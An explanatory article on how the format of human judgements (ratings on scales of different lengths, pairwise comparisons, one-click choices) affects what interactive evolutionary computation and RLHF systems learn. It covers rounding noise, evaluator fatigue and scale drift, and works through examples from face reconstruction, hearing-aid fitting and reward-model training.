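# Pairwise comparisons, ratings and one-click choices: how rounding noise and fatigue limit what AI systems learn from people

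## How human judgements steer a learning system

Learning from human judgement is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person's opinion of a system's output replaces a score that a computer would otherwise calculate. Engineers use these methods when nobody can express the score as a formula. A program can calculate how far a bridge will sag under a load, but it has no formula for whether a drawn face looks like the man a witness saw, or whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. People can usually judge these things, even if they could not draw the face or write the letter themselves.

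The methods all repeat the same loop. A system produces candidates, which may be images, sounds, robot movements or paragraphs of text, and a person judges them. A learning algorithm adjusts the system to fit those judgements, and the adjusted system produces new candidates for the person to judge. The system learns what the person wants only from these judgements. The person might click a favourite, score every candidate on a scale, or pick the better of two, and the format affects both how much of their opinion reaches the system and how soon they tire of giving it.

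### Breeding faces and hearing-aid settings

Researchers in interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) have worked on this trade-off since the 1990s, because their searches have to stop when the user gets tired. Ordinary evolutionary computation is a search method that imitates breeding. The computer uses a formula to score the fitness of each candidate solution in a population, then breeds the next generation from the fittest by mixing their parameters and adding random mutations. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, defines IEC as the same technique with a human user in place of the formula. He traces the field to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like figures on a computer by repeatedly selecting some and letting them mutate.

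A witness using a conventional police montage system to reconstruct a suspect's face must choose features such as the nose and eyebrows one by one, but most people do not remember faces that way. An interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) system shows whole faces instead. The witness marks the ones closest to the face they remember, and the algorithm combines their features to produce a new screen of faces. Other researchers have evolved line drawings of faces by the same method. The population must be small enough to fit on a screen. In one program for breeding abstract images, the user picks from 20 pictures and the program replaces them with 20 offspring.

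Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) is also useful for fitting hearing aids, because nobody else can hear what the wearer hears. In conventional fitting, a specialist measures the wearer's hearing, often with pure tones, and adjusts the aid to compensate for what is missing. In IEC fitting, the candidates are settings of the aid's signal processing. The wearer listens to speech or music through each setting and judges the sound, without needing to know what the settings are.

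In both examples, as Takagi describes it, the user estimates how far the output is from a target in their mind. The algorithm searches among filter coefficients or facial features, and the user's judgements are its only guide to where the target lies. It does not need to find an exact point, because either of two settings is acceptable if the wearer cannot hear the difference between them.

### Training a reward model

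The best-known use of the loop today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. A person could in principle supply each reward by hand. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this would take far too much human time, because training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

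While a simulated robot or game-playing program practised, people watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. A separate neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict those choices and supplied the rewards for all the practice that no person watched. Practising, comparing clips and refitting the reward model all happened at the same time, so people were always judging fairly recent behaviour.

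Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human judgements to further train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers the reward model scored highly. A team can repeat the last two steps, collecting new judgements on the improved model's answers.

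RLHF is now one of several methods for training a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated into late 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result. Human preferences are now used mostly to teach style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

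The reward model is the main difference from basic IEC, where the person judges each generation directly. It lets a modest number of judgements steer a great deal of training, but an error in those judgements can affect many answers that no person ever saw. IEC researchers have tried a similar substitution, using models that learn from a user's first few rounds of evaluation and then take over part of the judging (Pei and Takagi, 2018, *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation*). However, a single user supplies very little data for these models to learn from.

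### Four answers, three formats

Both pipelines are based on the assumption that each candidate has some worth to the person judging it, whether or not they are asked about it. This unobserved worth is called the candidate's latent value, and the judgements are attempts to measure it.

A chatbot has produced four answers to the request "explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Answer A is clear and correct. B is correct but rambles. C is correct but uses the vocabulary of a physics lecturer, and D gives the wrong explanation that the sky reflects the sea. Suppose that for one reader their latent values are 4.4, 3.6, 2.6 and 1.2. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody could observe them. A learning system receives only the reader's response, in one of three formats.

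A rating is a score for one item on a scale with a fixed number of levels. It is also called an absolute, cardinal or pointwise judgement. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises a rating as a mapping from the item judged to a number in a set, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10. On a five-level scale, the reader rates the four answers 4, 4, 3 and 1.

A pairwise comparison, or ordinal judgement, is a choice of the better of two items. Some interfaces also allow a tie. Four answers make six pairs, and our reader prefers A in all three of its pairs, B in two and C in one. A graded comparison also records how much better the chosen item is. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, gives the example of an eight-point scale for early versions of the chatbot Claude. The scale ran from strongly preferring one answer to strongly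 preferring the other and had no neutral midpoint.

In one-click selection, a person marks the preferred items in a displayed set or gives a thumbs-up, so each item gets one of two values. Image generators often ask the user to pick one picture from several, and many chatbots have a thumbs-up button. This is technically a rating on the shortest possible scale, and Takagi classifies it that way, but it feels quite different to use because the person can take in a whole screen and respond with a single action.

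| Answer | Latent value | Five-level rating | Click on one favourite | Thumbs up or down | Comparisons won, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4 | chosen | up | 3 |
| B | 3.6 | 4 | not chosen | up | 2 |
| C | 2.6 | 3 | not chosen | down | 1 |
| D | 1.2 | 1 | not chosen | down | 0 |

Even with a perfectly consistent reader, every format loses some information about the reader's preferences. The ratings give A and B the same score, although the reader likes A more. The click on a favourite identifies A but doesn't show whether the reader prefers the rambling answer or the false one. The six comparisons recover the whole order but not the strength of each preference, and they require six decisions. Ouyang and colleagues reduced that work by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time and then splitting each ranking into pairs, which yields six comparisons from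 four answers and 36 from nine.

### From latent value to recorded judgement

A real reader's judgement of the same item varies randomly, and this variation is called evaluator noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on it in 1927. People who compare the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions do not always choose the same one, so Thurstone concluded in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate around a typical level.

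Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, accordingly write a score as the item's latent value plus a random error from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A scale with a fixed number of levels adds one more step, because the person has to settle on a level that the scale offers:

> rating = the level nearest to (latent value + evaluator noise)

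Rounding noise, called quantisation noise in technical writing, is the gap between the rating a person would give on a continuous scale and the nearest available level. It interacts with noise in the person's judgement, because rounding can hide a small shift or turn it into a full point. Suppose a slightly sour mood lowers every judgement by 0.2. Answer A drops from 4.4 to 4.2 and still gets a 4, but Answer B drops from 3.6 to 3.4, so its rating falls from 4 to 3.

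For a comparison, what matters is the difference between the two latent values. Write a for the latent value of A and b for that of B:

> the person chooses A if (a − b) + evaluator noise is greater than zero

To turn this rule into a probability, one has to say what shape the noise takes. The Thurstone model assumes a normal distribution:

> P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise on the difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead:

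> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

When two answers have equal latent values, both formulas give each a 50% chance of winning. When the values differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-valued answer a 73% chance, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. In the example, B leads C by 1, so if the latent values are in Bradley–Terry units, the reader would prefer the rambling answer (B) to the technical one (C) about 73 times in 100. In the same units, A's lead of 3.2 over D gives A a 96% chance of being preferred.

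The Thurstone figure for a difference of 1 depends on the unit. It is 84% if s equals 1. In the simplest version of his law, Thurstone used the spread of impressions of a single item as the unit and assumed that the two items fluctuate independently. The noise on the difference is then about 1.41 times as large, which lowers the chance to 76%. These differences mostly reflect how the scale is marked off and have little to do with how people choose. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually look very similar once fitted to data. They also report that Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928 in work on chess, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related.

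A learning system uses the formula in reverse, estimating the latent values that make the recorded choices most probable. Reward models do this one comparison at a time. Suppose a reward model scores C one unit above B, and a contractor then prefers B. The model had given that choice a 27% chance, so the training penalty, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. Training then raises B's score and lowers C's. If the model had already scored B one unit above C, the penalty would have been 0.31 and the correction much smaller.

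Comparisons determine only the differences between values. Adding 10 to the latent value of all four answers changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons alone can't show whether all four are excellent or all four are poor. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

The formulas also overestimate how reliably people make easy choices. Under Bradley–Terry, an item with a lead of 5 wins more than 99% of the time, but people misread things and press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random, which lowers that figure to about 94%.

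A more basic objection is that latent value may not exist. Lambert points out that preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They also combine several qualities, such as accuracy and warmth, into one number. Thurstone himself called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". It seems fairest to treat latent value as an approximation and judge it by how well it predicts what people choose next.

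### Detail against effort

A finer scale lets people give more detail in each judgement, but using it takes more effort. In one interface that Shah and colleagues describe, a single score could take about 100 values, while a comparison supplies one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Takagi gives the example of a user who has to decide whether an image deserves 62 points or 63. Nobody can reliably perceive that difference, and trying to settle it is tiring.

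In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe the commonly used pairwise comparisons as a very limited way to give feedback. They want systems to accept more expressive feedback, including demonstrations and comments in ordinary language. But their framework also treats feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person giving it, including their exhaustion. A demanding format can therefore reduce the quality of later answers as well as their number.

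The judgement budget is the number of judgements people can or will supply before they tire or the time or money runs out. Formats use it up at very different rates. A screen of 20 images takes 20 ratings, one click on a favourite, or 190 comparisons to cover every pair. Averaging more judgements reduces evaluator noise, but slowly. If the errors are independent, the average of four judgements has half the noise of a single one, so a format whose answers are twice as noisy needs four times as many to be equally precise.

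## Rounding error, from hundred-point scales to a single click

A coarse scale adds noise to every answer, and a short calculation gives the amount. Take a scale that runs from 0 to 100 and divide it into equal levels of width w. With five levels, w is 20, and each answer counts as the middle of its level: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. A reader who would have said 64 on a continuous scale ends up at 70, a rounding error of 6. The error can never exceed half a level in either direction. If judgements fall anywhere within a level with equal probability, then every error between −w/2 and +w/2 is equally likely, and its variance is the average of its square:

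> rounding variance = (1/w) × ∫ e² de, taken from −w/2 to +w/2, = w² / 12

The square root of this, about 0.29 w, is the typical size of the error. Widrow, Kollár and Liu (1996), in *Statistical Theory of Quantization*, give the same result for computers, which must round every measurement of a continuous signal to a number they can store. If the rounding error has nothing to do with the evaluator noise, the two variances add:

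> total variance = evaluator variance + w² / 12

Suppose evaluator noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of a person's judgements of the same item fall within 10 points of their average.

| Levels | Width of a level | Rounding noise | Total noise | Judgements needed, relative to a continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 1.08 |
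| 7 | 14.3 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 50 | 14.4 | 17.6 | 3.08 |

The last column compares variances, because averaging n judgements divides the variance by n. Dropping from 100 levels to ten barely increases the variance. With five levels, a system needs about a third more judgements for the same precision, and with two levels about three times as many.

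A fine scale is worth having only for people who can use it consistently. If the evaluator noise is 20, a five-level scale requires only 8% more judgements than a fine one, since the rounding error is small next to the fluctuation in the person's opinion. If the noise is 5, it requires 2.3 times as many.

### What averaging can recover

The rounding error depends entirely on the value being rounded, but the formula treats it as fresh random noise. If a perfectly consistent reader values one answer at 62 and another at 66, both fall in the level from 60 to 80, so both count as 70. Asking again doesn't help, because the average of a thousand such ratings is still 70 for each answer.

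Evaluator noise allows a scale with levels 20 points wide to reveal the 4-point difference between the answers. With noise of 10, the reader's impression of the first answer falls below 60 about 42% of the time, so that answer gets the lower level. This happens to the second answer only 27% of the time. Over many ratings, the averages come out at 62.0 and 66.0. Engineers sometimes add noise, called dither, to a signal before rounding it for this reason.

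To detect such a small difference, the reader would have to rate each answer about 67 times before the gap between the averages was twice its standard error, compared with 50 times on a continuous scale. A company can average this way by pooling ratings from many people, but a single user of an interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) system cannot, because they rate each candidate only once.

Widrow and colleagues worked out when it is safe to treat rounding as added noise. Their rule of thumb for normally distributed values is that the standard deviation should be at least as large as one rounding step. To demonstrate, they recovered a smooth curve from counts of the US population in ten-year age bands, and it closely followed the year-by-year census figures.

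The five-level example doesn't meet this rule, because its noise is only half a level. The formula still works well in the middle of the scale, where it gives a total variance of 133 and a direct calculation gives about 130 to 136, depending on where the item falls within its level. It works less well at the ends, because an impression above 100 can only go into the top level. Items worth 90 and 95 get average ratings of 86.8 and 88.7, so a gap of 5 shrinks to less than 2.

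The formula no longer holds when the scale has only two levels. Suppose a thumbs-up means "better than 50". An item worth 80 gets one 99.9% of the time, and an item worth 95 gets one practically always, so the answers barely distinguish the two. Items near 50 get mixed answers, so an analyst who knows how large the evaluator noise is can estimate their values quite precisely from the proportion of thumbs-up.

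Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, derive the exact ratio of yes/no answers to continuous-scale answers needed for the same precision when there are many answers. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, for an item right at the cut-off, 2.3 for an item worth 60, 7.6 for one worth 70, and nearly 70 for one worth 80. The simple formula's factor of three is therefore too high near the cut-off and far too low away from it.

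They also prove that no method using yes/no answers can do better than 1.57, even if it moves the cut-off after every answer. Moving the cut-off once is enough to reach that limit. A first batch of answers shows roughly where the item lies, and the remaining questions use a cut-off close to it. A designer can do this with a question such as "is this worth at least 70?", but not with a plain thumbs-up button, because each user decides what deserves a thumbs-up.

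### Ties at the top

Coarse scales also make it harder for a breeding search to identify the best candidate. Many evolutionary algorithms use an elite strategy, which copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that an unlucky mutation can't destroy it. Suppose a witness sees three faces that would score 82, 88 and 97 on a continuous scale. On a five-level scale all three get the top mark, so the algorithm must pick one arbitrarily and has only a one-in-three chance of saving the face that would score 97. Ties also become more common as the faces improve, unless the witness becomes stricter.

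Worries about the added noise and the failure of the elite strategy led Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki to run a set of experiments, reported in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation* (1996; journal version 1998). They first ran a genetic algorithm, the standard form of evolutionary computation, with a computer in place of the user. They compared continuous scores with scales of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 levels, running each version ten times from different random starting points and averaging the results.

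A second simulation added realistic evaluator noise. To measure this noise, the team had one person score sets of 20 faces from generations 1, 10 and 20 five times, in shuffled order. They calculated how much that person's scores for the same face varied, then added random errors of that size to the simulated scores.

The number of levels made little difference over the first 20 generations, with or without the human noise. The progress curves for every pair of scales correlated at 0.99 or higher, but this is limited evidence that the scales performed alike, because two curves that both improve steadily will correlate strongly even if one lags behind throughout. The team also saw little difference between the curves themselves, which is more useful evidence.

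Coarse scales do eventually perform worse than fine ones, but according to Takagi's survey, the difference becomes significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations. People usually stop after 10 or 20, so they would rarely notice it.

The team then asked people how the scales felt to use. Eighteen people bred faces with three interfaces, entering their scores on a slider with the mouse:

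- all the faces at once, with 196 levels
- one face at a time, with 196 levels
- one face at a time, with five levels

Participants worked through three generations with an interface, then said how easy it was to judge the faces and enter the scores. When the faces appeared one at a time, people found five levels significantly easier than 196. There was no significant difference between five levels with faces shown one at a time and 196 levels with all the faces in view. Seeing all the faces together therefore seems to matter about as much as the scale, though a test with 18 people could easily miss a modest difference.

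A second test, with ten people, tried to combine the advantages of both scales. In each generation, the user first gave every face a rough score. The program then sorted the faces by score and switched the slider to fine steps so that the user could adjust the scores. People found this significantly easier than using five levels alone, even though it added a round of scoring. This is probably because sorting puts faces of similar quality side by side, so users can make fine adjustments by comparing neighbours. The fine adjustment also breaks ties among the top faces, where precision matters most.

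These tests ran for only three generations, and participants reported how easy the scoring was. Takagi's survey describes the result as a significant reduction in fatigue, but the tests don't show how many more judgements someone could give before tiring, or whether the final faces were any better.

### Why a particle swarm suffers more

The reassuring result about coarse scales applies to genetic algorithms, and it doesn't carry over to every search method. Nakano and Takagi (2009), in *Influence of Fitness Quantization Noise on the Performance of Interactive PSO*, compared a genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation (PSO). In PSO the candidates don't breed. Each one is a "particle" with a position in the space of possible settings and a velocity, and all of them move at every step. The velocity has three parts:

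> new velocity = c₁ × old velocity + c₂ × (best position found by the whole swarm − current position) + c₃ × (best position found by this particle − current position)

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the weight of each part. Nakano and Takagi expected the swarm to do well with human users because it is fast on simple problems and they assumed people's preferences change smoothly with the settings.

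They tested this with a simulated user on eight standard mathematical test problems. In each generation, this user divided the range between the worst and best candidates into equal bands and gave every candidate in a band the same score. The genetic algorithm performed about the same with 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 bands, but the swarm got steadily better as the number of bands rose.

With five rating levels, the swarm sometimes did much worse than the genetic algorithm. On one problem, where a perfect score is zero, the best candidate's score after 10 generations averaged 4.5 for the genetic algorithm and 25.6 for the swarm. After 20 generations, the averages were 1.5 and 18.4. There were exceptions, including a staircase-shaped problem on which the swarm stayed well ahead.

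The difference comes from how each method uses the scores. The genetic algorithm in these tests used them to set each candidate's chance of becoming a parent and to choose an elite of 5% to copy unchanged into the next generation. If two candidates worth 62 and 78 both receive a 70, they have equal chances of becoming parents, whereas exact scores would have made the better one 26% more likely to be picked. This distortion is modest and affects only two of many possible parents. Ties can also put the wrong candidates in the elite, but the other 95% of the next generation still comes from breeding.

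In a swarm, every particle steers towards a single "best" position. If 200 candidates are spread evenly over five bands, 40 of them tie for first place. The program then picks one of the 40 at random, and the whole swarm heads towards it. With 1,000 bands, there would usually be no tie for first place.

Rounding also affects the other two parts of the velocity. A particle that improves within the same band gets the same score, so the program doesn't treat its new position as better. The old velocity then carries earlier mistakes forward. To see which part mattered most, Nakano and Takagi used rounded scores for one part at a time and exact scores for the other two. Rounding any one part made the search worse by a similar amount, so fixing only one can't solve the whole problem.

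They tried to improve how the program chose the swarm's best position. Instead of picking one of the tied candidates at random, it averaged their positions. This helped on two problems with a single peak. With several peaks, averaging is risky because the average of two good positions can fall in the valley between them. A second version therefore sorted the tied candidates into two clusters and averaged within each. It didn't help on any of the eight original problems. It did better on an extra problem with four peaks, but only after about 50 generations, by which time a real user would have given up.

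The simulated sessions were also much longer than a person could manage. The paper lists 200 candidates and 50 generations, which would take 10,000 ratings. A later passage mentions 20 candidates, which would still take 1,000 ratings over 50 generations. The starting scores suggest that the five-level runs used the smaller population. On the simplest problem, their best candidate in the first generation scored about 6, against 1 in the runs with exact scores, before either search had made progress. The comparison between 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 levels is therefore better evidence about rounding than the comparison between five levels and exact scores.

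The swarm was also handicapped by having to compare scores from different generations, which meant the simulation had to correct for changes in what a score means. But that correction can't explain why the swarm improved when only the number of levels changed.

### One click per favourite

One-click selection is a rating scale with two levels, chosen and not chosen. Researchers in interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) call it simulated breeding, because the user acts like a pigeon breeder choosing which birds to mate.

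Simpler response formats lose a lot of detail. On a screen of 20 pictures, five-level ratings can carry at most 46 bits of information, marking any number of favourites at most 20 bits, and picking exactly one at most 4.3 bits. Evaluator noise and predictable answers reduce the actual information below these limits.

In return, the user does much less work. In the 2009 talk *New Frameworks of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi pointed out that scoring is much more tiring than clicking, because the user has to judge each candidate's level relative to the others and then enter it. He said the drawback of simulated breeding is that the search converges slowly, for lack of information.

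The exact loss from rounding to two levels depends on where the user's cut-off lies, as the yes/no calculation showed. Simulated breeding may have an advantage over a fixed standard such as "better than 50", because when a user picks the best few pictures on each screen, the cut-off rises as the pictures improve and stays among the better candidates. The click then separates the candidates that matter most to the search, although it still doesn't measure how good they are in absolute terms.

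Several researchers have tried to recover some of the missing detail by calculation. In basic simulated breeding, every unselected candidate scores zero, so a near miss gets the same score as a very poor candidate. Takagi's survey describes systems that give unselected candidates a score above zero. The simplest gives them all the same small score. Others estimate each one's score from how closely its parameters resemble those of the chosen candidates, assuming that similar parameters produce similar results.

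That assumption often fails for faces, where a small change to the mouth affects the impression far more than a large change to the hair. One group building a face-drawing system therefore measured similarity by how people perceive it rather than by the distance between parameters. All these methods save the user effort by guessing, but a wrong guess introduces a new error in place of the rounding error it was meant to reduce.

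### How many levels people can use

A hundred-level scale is only useful if people can tell a hundred levels apart, and classic evidence suggests they can't. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people identified sounds, tastes and shapes one at a time. In one, listeners learned a number for each of several tones, then heard a tone and had to give its number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting the tones into six classes without error.

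Other qualities gave similar results. People could distinguish about five levels of loudness and four of saltiness. They did best at judging the position of a pointer on a line, where they could distinguish 10 to 15 positions. The average across all the experiments was about 6.5 categories, and Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point scales on intuition alone.

The pointer experiment also compared two ways of answering. Some observers could give any number from 0 to 100, while others could give only the positions that the experimenter used. The two kinds of answer conveyed about the same amount of information, so in that task, at least, the extra levels neither improved nor reduced accuracy.

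Miller's limit applies to qualities that vary in only one way. People can recognise hundreds of faces, because faces differ in many ways at once. An overall rating could resemble either case, because a chatbot's answer has many qualities but the reader must combine them into a single number. Unlike the tones, matters of taste also have no correct labels.

Studies of questionnaires come closer to ordinary ratings. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, in random order, and 129 of them repeated the task one to three weeks later. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the ratings from the two occasions, where 1 means perfect consistency.

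| Levels | Test–retest reliability | Easy to use (0–100) | Quick to use (0–100) | Lets me express my feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 81 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

These seemingly small differences in reliability affect how many questions are needed. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of questions, matching the nine-level scale's reliability would take about twice as many two-level questions, or one and a half times as many five-level ones. People found the two-level scale quick but hated how little it let them say. They found the 101-level scale the slowest and hardest to use, and it was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-level scales.

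Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) dispute the idea that very fine scales are less reliable. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, they argue that earlier researchers underestimated continuous scales, partly because they grouped answers into categories before analysing them. They gave a career-interest questionnaire to 3,434 Taiwanese pupils in ten formats, from five levels up to a continuous slider. Gains in reliability slowed between seven and eight levels, but the 101-level scale and the slider had the highest reliability. For interest in practical, hands-on work, reliability was 0.63 with five levels, 0.73 with seven, 0.77 with nine and 0.84 with the slider.

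Rounding alone can't account for improvements of that size. Yang and colleagues also ran simulations in which only the rounding changed, and going from five levels to seven raised the reliability of a test of similar length from 0.840 to 0.848. The pupils may also have used the longer scales differently, or benefited from answering the same questions more than once in a session. The slider figures also come from different classes than the five-level ones, although the groups shared some formats so that the researchers could link them.

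Both studies measure how well a questionnaire tells people apart, but a system that learns from one person's ratings has to tell items apart. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, came closer to this second task by using data in which people had rated the same films twice. If the first rating helps to predict the second, both must reflect a stable preference, and the strength of the prediction gives the minimum information a rating carries about that preference. They found 0.42 bits per rating with two levels, 0.83 with six and 0.81 with ten. These figures are far below the 2.6 bits that Miller found for simple sensations, which suggests that opinions of films are much noisier than judgements of pitch. Extra levels help least when judgements are noisy, and here ten levels did no better than six.

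Kluver and colleagues also divided the information in each rating by the time it took. A two-level scale gave 0.11 bits per second and a ten-level scale gave 0.19. Those figures imply that a two-level rating took about 3.9 seconds and a ten-level one about 4.3, so the simpler scale saved little time and lost half the information. Most of the time presumably goes on forming an opinion, which any scale requires. The estimate combines two datasets, and the researchers noted that nobody had yet run an experiment in which users were given different scales and all rated the same films twice. The estimate also measures only time, and one rating may be more tiring than another that takes just as long.

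The evidence supports using five to ten levels for most ratings. Two levels lose a lot of information, and whether to go far beyond ten depends on how consistent the raters are. The labels on the scale may also matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so nobody had to round. The students' average scores still agreed best with the models' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Changing the range apparently changed how the raters used the numbers, an effect the rounding formula leaves out.

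## Why the same score changes meaning between raters and over time

The rounding formula assumes that a 4 means the same thing no matter who gives it or when. Scale drift is variation in what a score means, either between people or over time for one person. A finer scale doesn't help, because someone whose standards have risen will mark an item down whether the scale has five levels or a hundred. Averaging the scores from one sitting doesn't help much either, since drift tends to push them all in the same direction.

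### Scores depend on what came before

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, measured drift by showing online workers ten circles one at a time. The workers judged which tenth of the set each circle belonged to, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest, and could not change earlier answers. One group saw five small circles and then five large ones, while the other saw the same five large circles twice. The last five circles were identical for both groups, but their ratings averaged 8.99 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones.

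Much of that gap is legitimate, because workers were told to rate each circle relative to its own set, and the two sets differed. The second group's scores are better evidence of drift. Their average for the five large circles fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second, although neither the circles nor the set had changed.

Drift can make people score two items in the wrong order even when they know the right one. In another test, 50 workers scored five circles, starting with the smallest, then three larger ones, and ending with the second smallest. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored the two in the wrong order. When the first and last circles swapped places, 49 of 50 workers scored them in the right order.

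A perfectly attentive rater would make the same mistake. The rater has nothing to compare the first circle to, so its sensible score is 1/2, the middle of the scale. The last circle is larger than the first but is still the second smallest of the five, so its sensible score is about 1/3, lower than the first circle's. Wang and Pananjady prove that scoring this way minimises the expected squared error for a rater who doesn't know what is coming.

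The circles show a contrast effect, in which large items make the next one seem smaller. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator described the same effect, saying they tended to score texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row.

In other tasks, by contrast, a good item raises the score of the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that a machine translation scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker, so that the effects vary between workers and largely average out.

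### What goes wrong when a learner pools batches

In interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), the candidates are supposed to improve, so a user who scores each candidate relative to the others on the same screen becomes steadily stricter. Suppose the latent values run from 10 to 50 on a hundred-point scale in an early batch and from 40 to 80 in a later one, and the user divides each batch's range into five equal bands.

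| Score | Latent value in the early batch | Latent value in the later batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–18 | 40–48 |
| 2 | 18–26 | 48–56 |
| 3 | 26–34 | 56–64 |
| 4 | 34–42 | 64–72 |
| 5 | 42–50 | 72–80 |

An early 3 is worth about 30 and a later 3 about 60, but a learner that pools the batches treats them as equal. It also ranks an early item worth 50, which scored 5, far above a later item worth 60, which scored 3.

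Basic breeding avoids this problem because it only compares candidates within a generation, where the order is still right. The problem arises when a system trains a model on scores from many generations, for example to predict the user's scores so the user has fewer candidates to judge.

### Carrying items into the next batch

The repair developed in IEC is to show some items again. If a few items from one batch also appear in the next, any change in their scores gives an estimate of how far the user's scale has moved. In an example from Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, one item scores 3 in the first batch and 2 in the second, so the system adds 1 to every score in the second batch. With several repeated items, it uses the average change:

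> corrected score = raw score − average change in the repeated items' scores

Suppose the system carries over three items from the early batch in the table, worth 40, 44 and 50. They first scored 4, 5 and 5, but in the later batch they score 1, 1 and 2. These are drops of 3, 4 and 3, or 3.3 on average. Adding 3.3 to every score in the later batch moves the item worth 60 from 3 to 6.3, which correctly places it above the early 5s. Its exact position on the early batch's scale, extended upwards, would be 6.75. The shortfall comes from rounding.

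Such errors build up because each batch's correction depends on the one before. If a person's score for the same item typically varies by half a level, the average change across three repeated items has a standard error of about 0.4 levels. After nine corrections with independent errors, the standard error of the total would be about 1.2 levels. Choosing last round's winners as the repeated items also adds a bias. Some of them won partly by luck, so their scores will tend to fall even if the user's standards haven't changed, and the system will then raise the new batch's scores too much.

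Shifting the scores by a constant also can't correct a change in the width of the levels. If a late batch runs only from 70 to 80, one level covers 2 points of latent value instead of 8, both before and after the shift. Wang and Takagi introduced this method in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics* (2005), where they call it easy but rough.

They tested it with a simulated user who scored 20 candidates per generation in five equal bands, as in the example above. A neural network learned from the scores and helped choose which candidates to show next. On two mathematical test problems, the search improved faster when the network trained on corrected scores than on raw ones, especially in the first six generations. Training only on recent scores also helped, but less so once the scores were corrected. This fits the explanation, since old scores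 do the most harm when they are uncorrected.

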